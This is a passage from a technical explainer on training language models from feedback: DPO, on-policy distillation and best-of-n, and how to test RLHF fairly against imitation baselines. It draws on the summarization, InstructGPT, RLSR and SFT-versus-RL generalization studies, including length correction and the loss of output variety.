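Zhang and colleagues also replaced the labels with random ones. The policy could memorize them perfectly, while the reward model built on the same network could not. This fits the idea that DPO searches a larger space of possible scores, and suggests that a policy trained directly on noisy comparisons can fit the noise.

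### Learning from a stronger model's probabilities

On-policy distillation, which became popular in 2025, also trains on fresh text but needs no score for the finished answer. The model being trained, called the student, writes an answer. At each position, software compares the student's probabilities for the next token with those of a stronger model, the teacher, and training reduces

$$\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

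where $y_{<t}$ is the text the student has written so far.

Suppose the student gives three possible words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.65, and training the student to reduce it raises the probability of the second word. Software has the full list of probabilities from both models, so it can differentiate the divergence directly if it treats the earlier text as fixed. The student gets a correction at every token of its own writing, instead of one number at the end.

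The method requires a teacher that already has the desired quality and usually shares the student's vocabulary. It can pass on what a large model learned from an earlier round of human feedback, but that first model must be trained another way.

### Choosing a method

Best-of-$n$ is a sensible first step even for a developer who plans to train the model, because it tests with little compute whether people prefer the reward model's choices to answers picked at random. It can also be the final method when there are few requests and each one matters, or when the developer can't change the model's parameters.

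For a busy chatbot, fine-tuning on the best answers soon takes less computation than best-of-16. Sampling sixteen answers to each of 10,000 prompts means generating 160,000 answers once. Best-of-16 generates fifteen extra answers for every request, so it reaches the same total after about 10,700 requests. Fine-tuning suits a model that already gives good answers fairly often, and a developer should check that filtering does not remove the hard prompts.

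Offline DPO is sensible when generating text is expensive and the comparisons are close to what the policy writes. *OffSeeker* (2026) used it to train a system that researches questions over many steps, because online reinforcement learning would have cost too much. The fine-tuned model attempted each task several times, and its two best attempts were paired with its two worst, which gave four pairs per task and about 21,000 in all. Because the comparisons came from the model about to be trained, they avoided the worst of the coverage problem, which downloaded comparisons of another model's answers would not.

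Online DPO is worth the extra work if the reward model can rank the current policy's answers. To check this, a developer can have people compare a few hundred fresh pairs of these answers and count how often the reward model agrees with them. If agreement is close to 50%, the developer should collect better labels before using online DPO. The check should be repeated after each round because the policy will have changed.

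A policy gradient has an advantage over all these methods when the size of a score matters. DPO uses only which answer in a pair is better. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores either −1 or −3. Both penalties put the three answers in the same order, so they produce the same label for every pair. A policy gradient uses the scores themselves, so the larger penalty makes the model more cautious.

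## Checking the result against imitation alone

To test directly whether a model's answers are better than imitation could produce, a developer can train a second model on demonstrations alone. People then compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. A rising training score doesn't show this improvement over imitation, whichever method the developer chooses.

### What a fair comparison needs

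Both models should start from the same pretrained model, or the comparison will partly measure differences in pretraining. The prompts should be new and come from new users, since the same user tends to send similar requests. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by user, so no user's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. The people or models that judge the answers should not be the ones used to produce the training score. If labellers who like long answers train a reward model and then judge the model trained with it, its longer answers will look like an improvement in quality.

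The test also has to be large enough. A win rate of $p$ from $n$ independent comparisons has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a win rate of 55% could easily be chance. With 1,000, it is 1.6 points, and 55% would be good evidence of a real difference.

Length needs its own correction. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model of their labellers' choices with two ingredients, which system wrote each summary and how long the summaries were:

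$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(a_A - a_B + c \,\log\frac{n_A}{n_B}\right).$$

Here $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the strengths of the two systems, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $c$ measures how much labellers favour longer summaries. Setting the lengths equal gives the adjusted win rate. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, its summaries are 30% longer than the other model's, and $c$ is 1. The adjustment lowers the log-odds of winning from 0.41 to 0.14, so the adjusted win rate is 54%.

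This correction can remove too much. An answer may be longer because it covers something the reader needed, and the formula discounts that improvement as if it were padding. Reporting both the corrected and uncorrected figures is safer.

The hardest condition to meet is putting comparable effort into the supervised baseline. If a comparison takes three minutes and a demonstration takes fifteen, the time spent labelling 20,000 comparisons would be enough to write 4,000 extra demonstrations, and the baseline should be trained on those too. It should also get as many tries at finding good training settings as the RLHF model.

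### The summarization study

The 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues met most of these conditions. Its imitation and feedback models came from the same family of pretrained models, and the researchers held out about 5% of their 123,169 Reddit posts for validation. They limited the influence of length by keeping only posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long.

In the study's best-known result, labellers preferred the feedback model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for the imitation model. Model size can't explain this gap, because the feedback model had 1.3 billion parameters and the imitation model was ten times as large. At 6.7 billion parameters, summary length explains about a third of the gap between the two methods, but the feedback model still beat human-written summaries about 65% of the time after correcting for length.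 Labellers also gave 45% of that model's summaries the top mark of 7 for overall quality, compared with 20% for the imitation model's.

The improvement was largest in coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary included. Coverage is the quality most likely to need extra words, so the true effect probably lies between the raw and corrected figures.

The researchers then gave the Reddit-trained models news articles to summarize. The table shows results for models with 6.7 billion parameters.

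| Source of the news summary | Average length in characters | Overall quality (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 142 | 4.60 |
| Imitation on Reddit posts | 127 | 4.41 |
| Human feedback on Reddit posts | 175 | 5.25 |
| Imitation on news articles | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written highlights | 314 | 5.54 |

A model trained to imitate Reddit summaries was slightly worse at summarizing news than a model that had only been pretrained. Training with feedback on Reddit summaries made the model nearly as good at news as one trained on news. Differences in summary length explain between a fifth and a half of the gap between the two Reddit-trained models, depending on which model's figures one uses for the value of an extra character.

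The researchers could not afford a baseline that used the same amount of human effort. Their imitation model learned only from summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. It might have improved a great deal if the labellers had spent their hours writing summaries instead of comparing them.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues used human feedback to train models they called InstructGPT. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons (±2 points) against a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations. The smallest InstructGPT model's well-known win over GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size, doesn't show whether feedback improves on imitation, because GPT-3 had not been trained on demonstrations.

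Prompting also accounts for some of the advantage over GPT-3. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but this fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen set of examples before each instruction. Any test against a model without this training should give that model a good prompt, since adding one takes almost no effort.

The team also hired labellers who had supplied no training data, and their preferences were much the same as those of the training labellers. In another test, the team divided the training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in those four groups with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy. The feedback had therefore captured more than the quirks of individual labellers. But the new labellers were hired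 through the same companies as the training labellers, so their agreement doesn't show that a wider public would agree.

The imitation baseline was unusually strong in one way. Its loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after a single pass through the data, but people's ratings kept improving with further passes. The researchers therefore trained it for 16 passes and used the reward model to choose the final version. If they had stopped when the held-out loss was lowest, the baseline would have been weaker and RLHF's advantage over it would have looked larger.

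But the largest imitation model, used as a baseline, was trained with about a twelfth of the computing used for the largest InstructGPT model, and it learned nothing directly from the labellers' rankings.

InstructGPT also got worse at some standard tests. These scores are for the largest models, with no examples in the prompt. The first two tests are questions about a passage, and the third is translation.

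| Test | GPT-3 | Imitation | RLHF | RLHF plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Imitation caused most of the decline in scores on DROP, while reinforcement learning caused most of it on the other two tests. All three tests measure overlap with a reference answer, so a model that had learned to answer in fuller sentences could lose points even when its answers were right.

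To remedy the losses, the researchers mixed ordinary next-token training on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, as in the last column. Labellers liked the resulting model about as much as the one trained without this mix. In tests on the smallest model, raising the KL penalty to 100 times its usual strength instead did not remove the losses. A comparison with imitation should therefore include some tasks that neither kind of training was meant to improve.

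### The same demonstrations used in two ways

Both of those studies gave the feedback model extra human data. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) removed this difference by using the same demonstrations for both kinds of training. In one run, the model learned to imitate the demonstrations. In the other, it wrote eight answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning raised the probability of those closest in meaning to the demonstration.

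To measure closeness, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $E(y)$ is the list for the model's answer and $E(y^*)$ the list for the demonstration, the score is

$$r(y) = \frac{E(y) \cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y) \rVert \, \lVert E(y^*) \rVert}.$$

This equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Unlike the imitation loss, it gives nearly full credit to an answer with "little" where the demonstration has "small".

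They trained three models on two datasets of 100,000 demonstrations each and tested them on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares their answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The table gives win rates adjusted for answer length. The small embedding model had 33 million parameters and the large one had 8 billion.

| Model and dataset | Imitation | Similarity score, small embedder | Similarity score, large embedder | Imitation, then similarity score (large embedder) |
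|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Tülu | 4.1% | 8.6% | 7.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen 7B, Tülu | 8.3% | 16.4% | 14.2% | 17.5% |
| Qwen 32B, Tülu | 14.1% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.5% |
| Llama 8B, Infinity | 14.9% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen 7B, Infinity | 21.0% | 26.3% | 30.4% | 31.9% |
| Qwen 32B, Infinity | 37.1% | 35.9% | 42.2% | 46.5% |

Reinforcement learning alone usually beat imitation alone, but imitation did better in one case with the large embedder and in two with the small one. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning beat imitation alone every time. This second result is more useful because developers use that order in practice.

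The length adjustment favoured reinforcement learning here, whereas it did the opposite in the summarization study. For Qwen 32B on the Tülu data, the raw win rates were 10.9% for the model trained by imitation and 10.4% for the one trained on the similarity score with the large embedder. The second model's answers were more than a quarter shorter, so the adjustment turned a slight loss into a clear win. A reader who distrusts the adjustment would call this case a tie.

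On some tests with an answer key, imitation lowered the model's score and reinforcement learning did not. Qwen 7B solved 81.5% of a set of grade-school math problems before training, 73.5% after imitating the Tülu data, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning with the small embedder's similarity score as the reward. But imitation was better for programming, where it raised one test score from 56.7% to 65.2%, while reinforcement learning with that reward left it unchanged.

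The design nearly isolates the effect of the training method, but some other differences remain. The embedding model adds information about which texts mean the same thing that imitation training lacked. Wang and colleagues also used different software for the two kinds of training and gave imitation a learning rate 10 to 30 times higher. A higher rate moves a model further from where it started, which could by itself explain some of the lost math ability.

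None of these runs used human comparisons. The gains are therefore evidence that it helps to score whole answers the model wrote itself, but they don't show how much human judgements would have added.

### Does imitation only memorize?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) by training Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then changing the rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "northeast" and then had to use "left" and "right". Other tests kept the rules but changed what the model saw, from black cards to red ones or from New York to other cities.

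All runs started from a model that had already received some supervised fine-tuning. The researchers then used equal amounts of computing to train it further, either with more imitation or with reinforcement learning.

| Changed condition | At the start | After more imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values (text) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New direction words (text) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
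| Red cards (images) | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities (images) | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

More imitation training on one rule made the model worse at following another. The fall to 1.3% probably means that it kept giving compass directions after the instructions had changed.

The gains from reinforcement learning depended on letting the model try again during training after a checker identified what was wrong with its answer. Accuracy on the new card values rose by 6.0 points with ten such checks, but by only 0.5 with one. Practice at correcting mistakes may therefore matter more than the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning. Imitation training also had to come first. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, its output was so rambling that the checker could not find an answer to score, and every run failed.

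Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, used the same card game and tested the model at many points during imitation training. Accuracy with the new card values rose at first and then fell, while accuracy with the old ones kept improving.

| Model | Best point during imitation | End of imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 11B | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
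| Qwen 7B | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

By this account, imitation training teaches something general, but too much of it undoes that learning. Reinforcement learning then restores most of what was lost, but it never did better than the imitation model at its best, so stopping imitation early might have been enough. However, Jin and colleagues found the best stopping point by looking at results under the new rule, which a developer who doesn't know how conditions will change can't do.

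A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. Training hardly altered the amounts in the model's weight matrices, but it rotated the directions. Restoring the original directions in the first quarter of the model's layers recovered 70% to 80% of its performance under the changed rule, without any reinforcement learning. This makes it more plausible that the model had the ability all along.

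Both papers found that long imitation of one rule hurts performance on another, and that reinforcement learning can't repair a model after too much of it. They disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds a general skill or recovers one. The tests with new card values don't resolve this, because reinforcement learning improved accuracy there by at most about 6 percentage points and the models still failed most of the time. The gains on red cards and in new cities were much larger and are harder to explain as recovery, but Jin and colleagues tested only the new card values.

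The choice of demonstrations also matters. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) argues this for models that handle images and text, and filters the fine-tuning data to narrow the gap in generalization between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also notes that small models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning can outperform ones trained with reinforcement learning. Similarly, in Kutasov and colleagues' work on Claude, adding reasons to the demonstrations made them much more effective.

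Both rule-change experiments used tasks with an answer key. When a king's value changes from 10 to 13, a checker can still mark every answer right or wrong. There is no such check when a model trained on customer complaints has to write a condolence note. The summarization study's move from Reddit posts to news articles is closer to that case. Its result agrees with those of the rule-change experiments, but it concerns one task and models from 2020.

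### Less varied answers

A win rate compares one answer with another, so it can't show that a model has started giving everyone much the same reply. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives a reason to expect such uniformity, because its factor of $e^{r/\beta}$ can turn a tiny difference in score into a large difference in frequency.

Suppose a model can write ten condolence notes, each with a probability of 10%, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher than the rest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would choose that note over another only 52.5% of the time. At the optimum of the training objective, its probability rises to 45% with $\beta = 0.05$, the value in the summarization study, and to 94% with InstructGPT's value of 0.02. Training may stop well short of this optimum, but it pushes toward it. A difference of 0.1 could easily be noise in the reward model.

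A 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues, which Jin and colleagues cite for its evidence on generalization, also found that RLHF made a model's outputs much less varied than supervised fine-tuning did. The summarization study has an indirect sign of the same loss of variety. The hardest pairs to judge were two summaries sampled at a high temperature from the same feedback-trained model. The researchers agreed with one another on only about 65% of these pairs, compared with about 80% when choosing between an imitation model's summary and a human-written one. The lower agreement may be because the two summaries were nearly alike, or because both were good.

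In their survey, Jiang and colleagues describe a similar problem in reinforcement learning more generally, called entropy collapse, in which the model's probabilities concentrate on a few tokens. Many methods add a bonus for uncertainty to prevent it. The survey also covers a version of supervised fine-tuning designed to preserve variety, so imitation can reduce variety too.

Less variety is harmless in a bank's reply about a stolen card, and may even be welcome. It is a problem for brainstorming, fiction, and any product that offers users several drafts. It also makes further training harder, because policy gradient training relies on comparing answers, and there is almost nothing to compare in a group of nearly identical ones.

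To measure the loss of variety, a developer can sample sixteen answers to each of fifty prompts from both models and have people count the distinct approaches in each set. The developer should first adjust the models so that their answers are of similar quality. Lowering an imitation model's temperature improves its typical answer but also makes its answers more alike, so a comparison at temperature 1 can exaggerate how much variety RLHF has removed.

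### Data, practice or algorithm

When a feedback-trained model beats an imitation model, the gain could come from the extra human judgements, training on the model's own text, or the algorithm. A developer can separate their effects by training a few more models.

| Training | Extra human effort | Fresh text from the model | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | No | No | No |
| Imitation with more demonstrations | Yes | No | No |
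| Offline DPO on comparisons | Yes | No | No |
| Repeated fine-tuning on the best-scored answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| RLHF with a policy gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The summarization and InstructGPT results compare the first row with the last, so they don't show which change mattered. *RLSR* keeps the demonstrations fixed but changes the other two factors at once. The experiments with online and offline DPO, described in the previous section, kept the human data and the loss fixed, and training on fresh text scored by a reward model still helped.

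In the summarization study, Stiennon and colleagues also compared summaries from reinforcement learning with the best of many samples from the imitation model. When the two methods reached the same average learned score, labellers judged their summaries similar in quality. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the learned score, and that the policy gradient mainly built that improvement into the model so that users no longer had to wait for hundreds of samples.

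Researchers have most often left out the second row. Even in Kutasov and colleagues' work, where supervised training and reinforcement learning had similar effects, the demonstrations came from models that had already been through RLHF. Most demonstrations that a developer could now buy or generate also come from such models. A clean test would need new examples written by people. Newer methods that Jiang and colleagues survey make such a test harder still, because they mix imitation and reinforcement learning in a single run.

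A developer with a small budget can still learn a lot from two of these checks. The first is to compare the RLHF model's answers with the best of sixteen answers from the imitation model, chosen by the reward model used in RLHF. If people like both sets of answers equally, the policy gradient has saved computing time and added little else. The second is to spend a tenth of the labelling budget on new demonstrations and see whether training on them improves the imitation model. If it does, the baseline was too weak, and the gain from feedback is smaller than it looked.
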